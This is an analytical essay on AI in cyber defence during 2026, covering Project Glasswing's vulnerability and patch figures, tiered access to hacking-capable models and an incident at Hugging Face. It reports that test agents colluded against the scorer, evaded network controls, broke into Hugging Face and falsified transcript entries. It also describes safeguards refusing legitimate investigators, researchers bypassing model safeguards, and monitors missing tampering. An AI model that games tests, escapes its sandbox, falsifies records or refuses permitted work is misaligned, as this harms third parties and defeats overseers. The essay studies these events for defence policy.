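| Have a person approve payments | No |
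| Use AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond | Existing models can do this now, but defenders may need better ones as attackers improve |

Government-backed hackers still exploit old security flaws. In October 2026, agencies from seven countries described how hackers linked to the Chinese government were stealing data from organisations around the world. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) lists eight flaws, with catalogue numbers dating from 2014 to 2023. Updates that were already three years old would have fixed all eight.

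The last row of the table comes closest to the defensive argument. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to keep an advantage as models improve. If an attack can take less than three hours, an organisation with no security staff on duty overnight needs software that can react without them. In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would "almost certainly be critical" to resilience for the next decade.

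That assessment also predicted a divide between systems that keep pace and a larger number that do not. Organisations keep pace by adopting new capabilities as they appear, which is harder when the capabilities appear faster. Acceleration could therefore leave more organisations behind, even though it would give the best-prepared defenders better tools.

### Booz Allen and "cyber overmatch"

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, calls more directly for speed. It argues that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch", meaning a lasting advantage over its adversaries in both attack and defence. It rejects equality with attackers as too dangerous.

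Booz Allen bases this on a test in which 18 American and Chinese models attacked a realistic company network. It scored the models from the network's logs, so a model's false report of success earned no points. Half the score depended on how far the model got through an attack, with and without a stolen login, and the other half on how well it found flaws in software. All but one of the models broke into the network and four gained full control of it, but the firm judged that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos could carry out the entire sequence. Booz Allen has since tested newer models and revised some of the rankings.

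The firm has an obvious financial interest in the conclusion. It earns nearly all its revenue from the US government and sells cybersecurity and AI services to the military and intelligence agencies, so it could expect to win some of the contracts that a drive for overmatch would create. That is a reason to check whether the recommendation follows from the test's results, but it does not make the test wrong, and the results fit with what attackers did that autumn.

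Booz Allen's report only partly supports accelerating AI. The firm wants faster automated defences, continuous testing of the world's models and binding deadlines for critical infrastructure to prepare. The deadlines would require no new model. The firm also found that the software around a model can greatly increase what the model achieves, so the government could gain a good deal by building better defensive tools around existing models. The report is mainly about China, and it does not show that criminals or terrorists are close to an ability that only the next frontier model could stop.

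The call to develop attack and defence together also raises the problem of EternalBlue, since somebody would have to keep the offensive tools secret. Booz Allen's own record shows the risk. Edward Snowden was working for the firm when he took the NSA's documents in 2013, and three years later the FBI arrested another of its employees, Harold Martin, who had spent two decades taking secret material home.

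## Project Glasswing and restricted access to hacking-capable models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was too good at hacking. The company instead gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had anything similar. This scheme, Project Glasswing, is the best-documented case of managed access, which means giving a model with dangerous abilities only to vetted users. It is also a good test of whether defenders lacked a frontier model or something else.

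### Early access and the "decisive lead"

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access to the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

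Anthropic also wrote that these abilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

The case for early access does not establish the need for a decisive lead. That lead depends on how soon the next model arrives and how far behind rivals are, not on who uses the current one. A government could widen it without accelerating AI, for example by restricting chip sales. The attackers Anthropic named in the announcement were states (China, Iran, North Korea and Russia). A lead over China would not stop a gang from renting an American model and getting round its safeguards.

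In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. If those developers would have finished on the same date regardless of what Anthropic did, training Mythos Preview early gave defenders months they would not otherwise have had.

But Anthropic had at least one close competitor. Schneier reports in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that within a week, OpenAI announced that it too had a model it would not release to the general public. If OpenAI had sold that model to anyone who wanted it, Anthropic's partners would have had very little head start. Their head start depended at least as much on both companies restricting access as on how early Anthropic finished its model.

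### From 23,019 findings to 97 patches

Besides giving the model to partners, Anthropic used it to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May with the same main title as the announcement, gives the first results. By its own estimate, the model had found 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 per cent of the 1,752 to be real and 62.4 per cent to be high or critical.

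Very few flaws had been fixed by then. Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) posted the totals from Anthropic's new public dashboard to a mailing list. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and to its knowledge the projects had patched 97. These totals cover flaws of every severity, so they do not follow directly from the 1,752 flaws that reviewers had checked.

In September the security company VulnCheck examined the ledger in which Anthropic records each finding. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. He suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. The ledger also contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91 per cent of the findings it had checked were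 real.

Anthropic's definitions address part of this, because a withdrawn finding can still be a real flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company may withdraw an entry because somebody already knew about the flaw or because an edit to the details created a new entry. But Garrity was right that the records needed work. In November Anthropic found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of each other. It stopped counting the duplicates, which made some of its totals lower than in October. Its notes do not explain why the September patch figures differed.

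The newest figures are from 2 November, on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. They include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

| | 22 May | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | Fewer than 2,600 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 (ledger) or 421 (dashboard) | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws by November, up from 6 per cent in May. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Open-source software has so far been close to the case in the earlier calculation about a program with 100 flaws, where defenders who fixed only a tenth of what they found gained almost nothing from better tools.

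In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and most of the reports were newer than that. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the patch. The third reason, which Anthropic called a "genuine problem", was that it was adding work for people who already had too much.

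The first reason, the 90-day period, can no longer explain why so many flaws have no known patch. By 2 November, every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60 per cent of the flaws would still have had no known patch, though duplicates and unannounced fixes probably make the real share smaller.

### Where the findings pile up

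Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability as a finding, so findings first wait in a queue to be checked. An outside firm reproduces each problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, about one in six of the total, and confirmed 94 per cent of those reviewed. Anthropic says this human review limits the speed of the whole process.

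Confirmed flaws are not always reported immediately. The security firms had confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had been through this review. Maintainers already knew about some of the others, and Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report the rest. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. This reduces the firms' backlog, but maintainers then have to identify the false alarms themselves.

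Waiting is risky because other people can find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone helpful had found those flaws first, but a criminal could have.

The next delay is at the projects themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the download tool curl, describes the work in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). For each report, he has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared and explain it to the public. By May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate, and the reports were better and longer than ever. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them. He worried about his team's health and wanted the companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers.

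Other maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. According to Anthropic, a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. A project with one or two active maintainers would fall behind if it received even one report of such a flaw a week.

Finally, users have to install the patch. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, even if users haven't installed it. WannaCry hit hospitals that had not applied a patch released two months earlier.

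Better models could shorten some of these queues. By June many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before releasing it. A model that raised fewer false alarms and wrote trustworthy patches would save maintainers a great deal of time. They would still have to judge whether a change might break software that millions of people use, and those people would still have to install it.

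### Companies that repair their own code

Some partners did far better than the open-source projects. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code and can release an update themselves, without having to convince an outside maintainer that a bug is real.

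The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Together the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed, so nobody can compare their overall rate of fixing flaws with that of the open-source projects.

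Anthropic's clearest figure on repairs comes from Claude Security, a tool it sells that searches a company's code and suggests fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That was more than 20 times the 97 patches then recorded for the open-source search with Mythos Preview. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the customers' flaws may have been easier and fixing their own code required no outside disclosure. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers.

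These results support giving early access to organisations that can act on what they find. Mosk's comparison also supports this, since attackers exploited a smaller share of new flaws at firms with early access. Volunteer projects would probably have benefited more in those months from extra money for maintainers than from a stronger model.

### Could weaker models have done the same?

Schneier, one of Glasswing's sharpest critics, writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models is "just not true". He also complains that almost nothing has been patched and that Anthropic will not release the data needed to check its claims.

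Schneier (2026) had explained the problem with the data more carefully in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay with David Lie. They wrote that Anthropic had shown that experts usually agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model flagged safe code. The May figures partly filled this gap, since most of the findings that reviewers had checked were real. Schneier's flat denial that Mythos is better is harder to defend, since he also says that outsiders lack the data to judge.

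The test on curl gives him some support. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, and someone else ran the model on curl and sent him the report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

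Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the AI tools he had used before, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in curl, the security company Aisle had found six and Mythos Preview one. Aisle combines several models, some open source, with its own software.

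But curl is an unusual case. Its developers have tested it heavily for decades, and Stenberg points out that earlier AI tools had already removed many of the easier bugs, so a strong model had less left to find than it would in a neglected program. Still, he thinks any good modern model would find a huge number of flaws in a project that has never used AI to check its code. If he is right, the maintainers of neglected programs don't need Mythos yet either.

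Aisle also tried to reproduce Anthropic's most impressive discoveries with small, cheap models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models the part of the FreeBSD operating system where Mythos had found a flaw. All eight spotted it. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), compared with at least $25 for Mythos Preview. The old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight models worked out the whole problem.

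Fort had made the task much easier by choosing the right piece of code for the models. Finding it among thousands of files is a large part of the work, and he says his tests did not cover this. The models also did badly on a follow-up test with the repaired FreeBSD code. Of six models that each examined it three times, three reported a flaw every time, and only one never did. Maintainers who already receive too many reports would gain little from such a tool unless something else removed the false alarms.

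Aisle's record on real software is better evidence. Fort says that since mid-2025 the company's system has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one security release of the encryption library OpenSSL. Aisle also reports finding three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it. Aisle sells a rival product, so it has a reason to play down Mythos, but outsiders can check the vulnerabilities that the projects have confirmed.

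Aisle found those three flaws without Mythos, which had missed them, so stronger models may not find everything that weaker ones do. However, Aisle may just have searched for longer or in different places. An attacker with good software and an ordinary model might also find flaws that Mythos missed.

### What Mythos could do that earlier models could not

Outside tests leave little doubt that Mythos Preview was a real advance, at least in attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, a level at which no model had completed any task before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step break-in of a company network. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.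 The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version, which Anthropic's partners received, finished in six of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no security staff trying to stop the model, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

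Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. On that skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. In a comparison that Schneier and Lie cite, Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model produced two.

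Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at *finding* flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise could be because the model was better, or because Anthropic's free credits paid for far more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them.

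The clearest improvement was in building working attacks, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders can use it too, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first.

Epoch AI adds that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at judging how serious a flaw is, but still seems to overstate it. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that high. An overworked maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would treat nearly every finding as urgent.

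In a short piece from April, Schneier argues that defenders currently have an advantage over attackers, which he expects to shrink as more powerful models reach the public. An AI can find a flaw in order to fix it more easily than it can find the flaw and also build an attack, so defenders can do useful work with models that are not yet good enough for attackers. His argument supports using existing models quickly, but it counts against accelerating the next ones unless developers can keep them from attackers.

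All this gives some support to premise 2, that defence lacks frontier capability, but only for a narrow group of defenders. Browser makers, operating-system developers and large security companies have usually fixed the easy flaws already, and they have the staff to act on subtle ones. Most other organisations still have easier flaws to find and known ones to fix.

### June 2026: the strongest models disappear

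On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, was open to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

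| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from both, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that only vetted organisations will get GPT-5.6 at first |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Anthropic's models |
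| 1 July | Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5 |

The government acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

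Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so because it wanted the order lifted. It also did not claim that weaker models could match everything Mythos 5 could do. But its evidence and Aisle's both indicate that models already on sale could do a good deal of ordinary work on vulnerabilities.

The withdrawal partly tested how much defenders depend on the newest models. They lost less than the headlines suggested, because the two models had been available for only three days and Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) told customers that the company's other models were unaffected, so Glasswing partners presumably kept Mythos Preview.

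Customers across the security and technology industries were still frustrated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), which notes that Anthropic had been about to give more businesses access. Foreign organisations had more reason to complain than American ones, because Anthropic was still negotiating over its partners abroad when the government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June.

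Security experts said companies could still improve their security without Mythos. Phil Venables, Google Cloud's former security chief, told Axios that companies panicking about losing Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their code and find "a ton of vulnerabilities." Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC said that fundamentals such as controlling who can reach data and keeping up with known flaws mattered most, whether or not a company had access. Axios also cited Verizon's finding that only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved a software vulnerability, so a better tool for finding flaws would not directly have stopped the rest.

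BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports similar advice for companies that run industrial equipment. Victor Wieczorek, of the security firm GuidePoint, thought people were focusing too much on Mythos and on finding vulnerabilities. His team used language models to write and analyse long reports, and he suggested that industrial security staff use them for routine work unrelated to patching.

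No major attack is publicly known to have succeeded because a defender had lost access to Mythos 5. This is only weak evidence that defenders can do without frontier models, because the loss lasted just nineteen days and criminals did not have Mythos 5 either. A harder test would be a year in which defenders kept older models while attackers' models improved. Open-weight models were already getting closer to the frontier, as Kimi K3 showed in July.

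The episode also showed that access to a frontier model can disappear overnight, which is a good reason for defenders to be able to switch to another one. After Anthropic restored Fable 5, its new safeguards made it less convenient for ordinary users. They blocked more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the Amazon technique, but also more harmless requests during routine programming.

OpenAI accepted the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, but according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not believe this kind of government process "should become the long-term default".

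### Who should get access?

Anthropic began with a small group of organisations and in June invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care, which the first group had barely covered. It estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But it wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and no company could choose that many partners one by one.

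OpenAI has preferred broader, tiered access. *Beyond Glasswing*, by Ee and Kraprayoon, describes how qualifying defenders can get different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work, with safeguards that vary by level. The paper reports that OpenAI calls this approach "controlled acceleration". The approach accelerates defenders' access to models, so it does not depend on training the next model sooner.

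Anthropic has since moved towards the same design. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. All three include its most capable models, with fewer of the usual blocks on hacking requests. The original Glasswing members moved into a tier called Specialized Access. Anthropic's newest restricted model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also available to vetted life scientists.

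Tiered access lets more defenders use these models, but each additional user might misuse them or have a password stolen. The number of partners is therefore a poor measure of success. A developer would do better to give the strongest model to someone who can fix widely used software, and a safer one to a company that only needs help installing updates.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have commercial reasons to restrict access. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* observes that selective access lets them make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from attackers. Schneier and Lie object that a private company is deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure get protected first, while the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say. They want independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funding for academic and civil-society researchers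 to use the models. They do not think Anthropic should have released the model to everyone.

Hospitals and utilities are a particular problem because much of their software is unlike the code the models were trained on. Schneier and Lie expect Mythos to work best on browsers, Linux and popular open-source programs, and worse on medical devices, industrial controls and old specialised systems. An attacker who understands such a system could supply the missing knowledge. They therefore propose giving access to more specialists, such as people who secure medical devices or engineer control systems. Giving access to a few hundred of these experts might help hospitals more than giving it to every hospital's IT department.

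Ee and Kraprayoon would choose defenders by two criteria. The first is reach, since a company that already manages security for thousands of clients can protect them all by improving its own tools. The second is how much harm an attack would do and how long recovery would take. They note that a power grid with good fail-safes might be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could be out of action for days.

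They would then have American national laboratories build digital copies of industrial control systems, so that developers could test new tools without the risk of cutting off a real water supply. Governments could promise to buy tools that met a set standard, which would give security companies a reason to serve customers they now neglect. The proposals also include a national programme to train the engineers who would install the tools.

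Most of this could be done with models already on sale. It would take money and several years, and laboratories would keep releasing new models in the meantime. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that banks and pension funds help pay for it, because they would lose heavily if attackers undermined the open-source software they rely on.

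## The Hugging Face intrusion and AI as a defence against rogue AI

Restricting who can use a model does not prevent attacks that the model carries out while its developer is testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No criminal, terrorist or government took part. OpenAI has since used the incident to argue that defenders urgently need AI, but the incident is also evidence that the race to build more capable models can itself produce an attacker.

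### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

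OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and got round the controls intended to block their internet access. They then looked on Hugging Face for material about the test.

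| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a shared message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs a system that the agents had disrupted, then resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
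| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took passwords, limited internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says this did not affect customer data.

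The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that program. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

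Hugging Face noticed the attack well before OpenAI understood its part in it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

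### A preview of future attackers, or a product of the race

In *The Defender's Window*, an August post, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, treats the incident as a preview of what typical attackers will be able to do within months. He argues that every company has old security flaws that AI will make easier to find, and that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Defenders therefore have a limited time, the "defender's window", to find and fix the flaws first.

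He gives his own website as an example. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check it, and in about 15 minutes the model found 13 problems, such as a setting that let other people forge emails from him. It fixed them in about an hour. Many of the problems were probably harmless on their own, but most owners of small websites would never have looked for them.

In the ARTEX attacks that autumn, people with little expertise ran largely automated break-ins, which bore out part of Brockman's forecast. But few criminals could soon repeat the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and that the agents behind the attack used an exceptional amount of computing. A gang would have to buy or steal that much computing.

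The opposite lesson is that this attacker existed only because OpenAI had built it. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress cited the incident as evidence that AI can evade human control. OpenAI's findings support part of this criticism. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training rewarded some of that behaviour. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards, which implies that nobody had to run the test this way.

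These lessons conflict only if better defence requires faster training, and Brockman does not claim that it does. None of the ten steps he recommends requires a model that defenders cannot already get. OpenAI itself responded by pausing a major stage of training for models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company has released stronger models since then, so the pause did not halt progress for long.

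### What OpenAI's campaign asks for

OpenAI turned Brockman's argument into a campaign. At the end of August it published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with the support of more than 150 organisations. A week later, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support, starting with American defenders that have little money, such as water utilities and local banks. On 21 October it published a policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

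| Proposal | Where OpenAI makes it | Does it need stronger models? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the riskiest weaknesses, replace old systems and tighten access | Open letter | No |
| Give hospitals, water utilities and local governments defensive AI and hands-on help | Open letter | No, existing models would do |
| Use cheaper models widely and frontier models for the hardest problems | Open letter | Not for most of the work, though newer models may solve more of the hardest problems |
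| Keep testing defences against frontier hacking abilities | Open letter | Partly, because the tests have to keep up with attackers |
| Require developers, hosting services, businesses and users to secure the systems they control | Blueprint | No |
| Put advanced AI into defenders' hands | Blueprint | No, this means wider access |
| Train models to write extremely secure code and to prove that software is secure | Brockman's post | Yes |

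Only the last proposal clearly requires new models, and developers could pursue it through specialised training. The others mostly concern money, access and old security problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, likewise describes the alliance using existing models, at up to 300 billion tokens a month.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in these recommendations because it sells the tools it wants defenders to adopt. Much of the $1 billion is discounted use of its own products, which probably costs the company less than giving the same sum in cash. However, Brockman also tells readers to consider competitors' tools, and many of the recommendations would bring OpenAI no revenue.

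OpenAI also tried its own advice. Its guide to what it calls a "Defense Factory" describes how more than 250 staff used its latest models to find and fix flaws in over 100 parts of its business. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. The models wrote all the patches, and the company later withdrew only 0.53 per cent of them. This looks far better than the results of the simple repair agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, although a patch can be wrong without anyone withdrawing it.

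That is some evidence that better models can help repair flaws as well as find them. But the staff also had to work out which team owned each system and remove duplicates, which made up 37 per cent of the findings. They discovered that some patches their engineers had approved were not yet running on every machine. A water utility might have to do the same work with two technicians instead of 250 people.

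OpenAI's diagram shows the window as the gap between defenders using frontier models and attackers using open-weight ones. Training the next frontier model sooner would not widen the window if open-weight developers kept following a few months behind. This is consistent with the blueprint, in which OpenAI says that safety must keep pace with capabilities and promises separate proposals for "pacing the frontier".

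### The safeguards that locked out defenders

Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse, so they turned to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked the work because analysing an attack means submitting real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reported the problem.

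The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They ran it on the company's own computers, which kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

The episode counts against premise 4, that defenders can use frontier capabilities in time. Hugging Face had skilled staff and access to frontier models but could not use those models for this job when it needed them. A more capable model with the same safeguards would not have helped more. Developers also tend to put stronger safeguards on more dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so the newest model may be the most likely to refuse.

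The incident also counts against premise 2, that defenders lack frontier capability. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but it was good enough to read the logs after the attack. That may be easier than stopping an attack in progress, but Hugging Face also credits AI with helping it detect the intrusion.

Developers can fix much of this by vetting defenders in advance through the access tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme within days, and Brockman advises organisations to get approved and practise before they need the access. But many small organisations will not think to apply until after an attack. Hugging Face recommends that organisations have a capable model ready to run on their own computers, which is harder for a clinic than for an AI company.

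Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this lesson because its business depends on openly available models. But it wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Attackers can also use any model that is available to defenders without an identity check.

### Could aligned AI police rogue AI?

Some people, including Pachocki, hope that aligned AI will protect the world from rogue AI. For this to work, the defending AI must be trustworthy and have the authority to stop the rogue AI, which must be detected in time. Even then, a good defender could lose if attack is much easier than defence.

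The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt that AI defenders would be trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But it would have been rash to rely on copies of the same model to guard Hugging Face.

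However, these agents were running without their normal protections. OpenAI later found that with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold. That figure may overstate how much safer a group of agents would be, because when agents share discoveries, one that finds a way in can open it to hundreds of others.

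A defensive AI also requires less trust if it has less power. An AI that only reads other agents' reasoning and raises alarms cannot break into anything, though it could still fail to report what it sees. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind but was not using them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

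Earlier detection would have helped only if people had acted on it. OpenAI had warning signs in May and an alert in June, but staff let the test continue. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants software to eventually shut down the worst cases automatically.

Records may become less reliable as agents learn to alter them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These were small trials, intended to fool the scoring program rather than people. Because there was so much material, the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it had missed some of the tampering.

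Even a trustworthy defender that detects an attack may not be allowed to stop it. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but it could not switch them off, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) consider this problem for AI powerful enough to take control from humanity in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They assume that a defensive AI must obey the law because its owners are liable for what it does, while a rogue AI can steal money and computing power. But the defender may also have advantages, such as public trust and help from the authorities.

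They describe several legal forms that a defensive AI could take. One run by a private security company could protect its clients' systems but do little elsewhere. A police AI would have wider powers, but only within its own country and only after somebody had broken the law. One run by an army or a secret service could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. The last form, an AI that takes over the functions of a state, would need to be exceptionally trustworthy.

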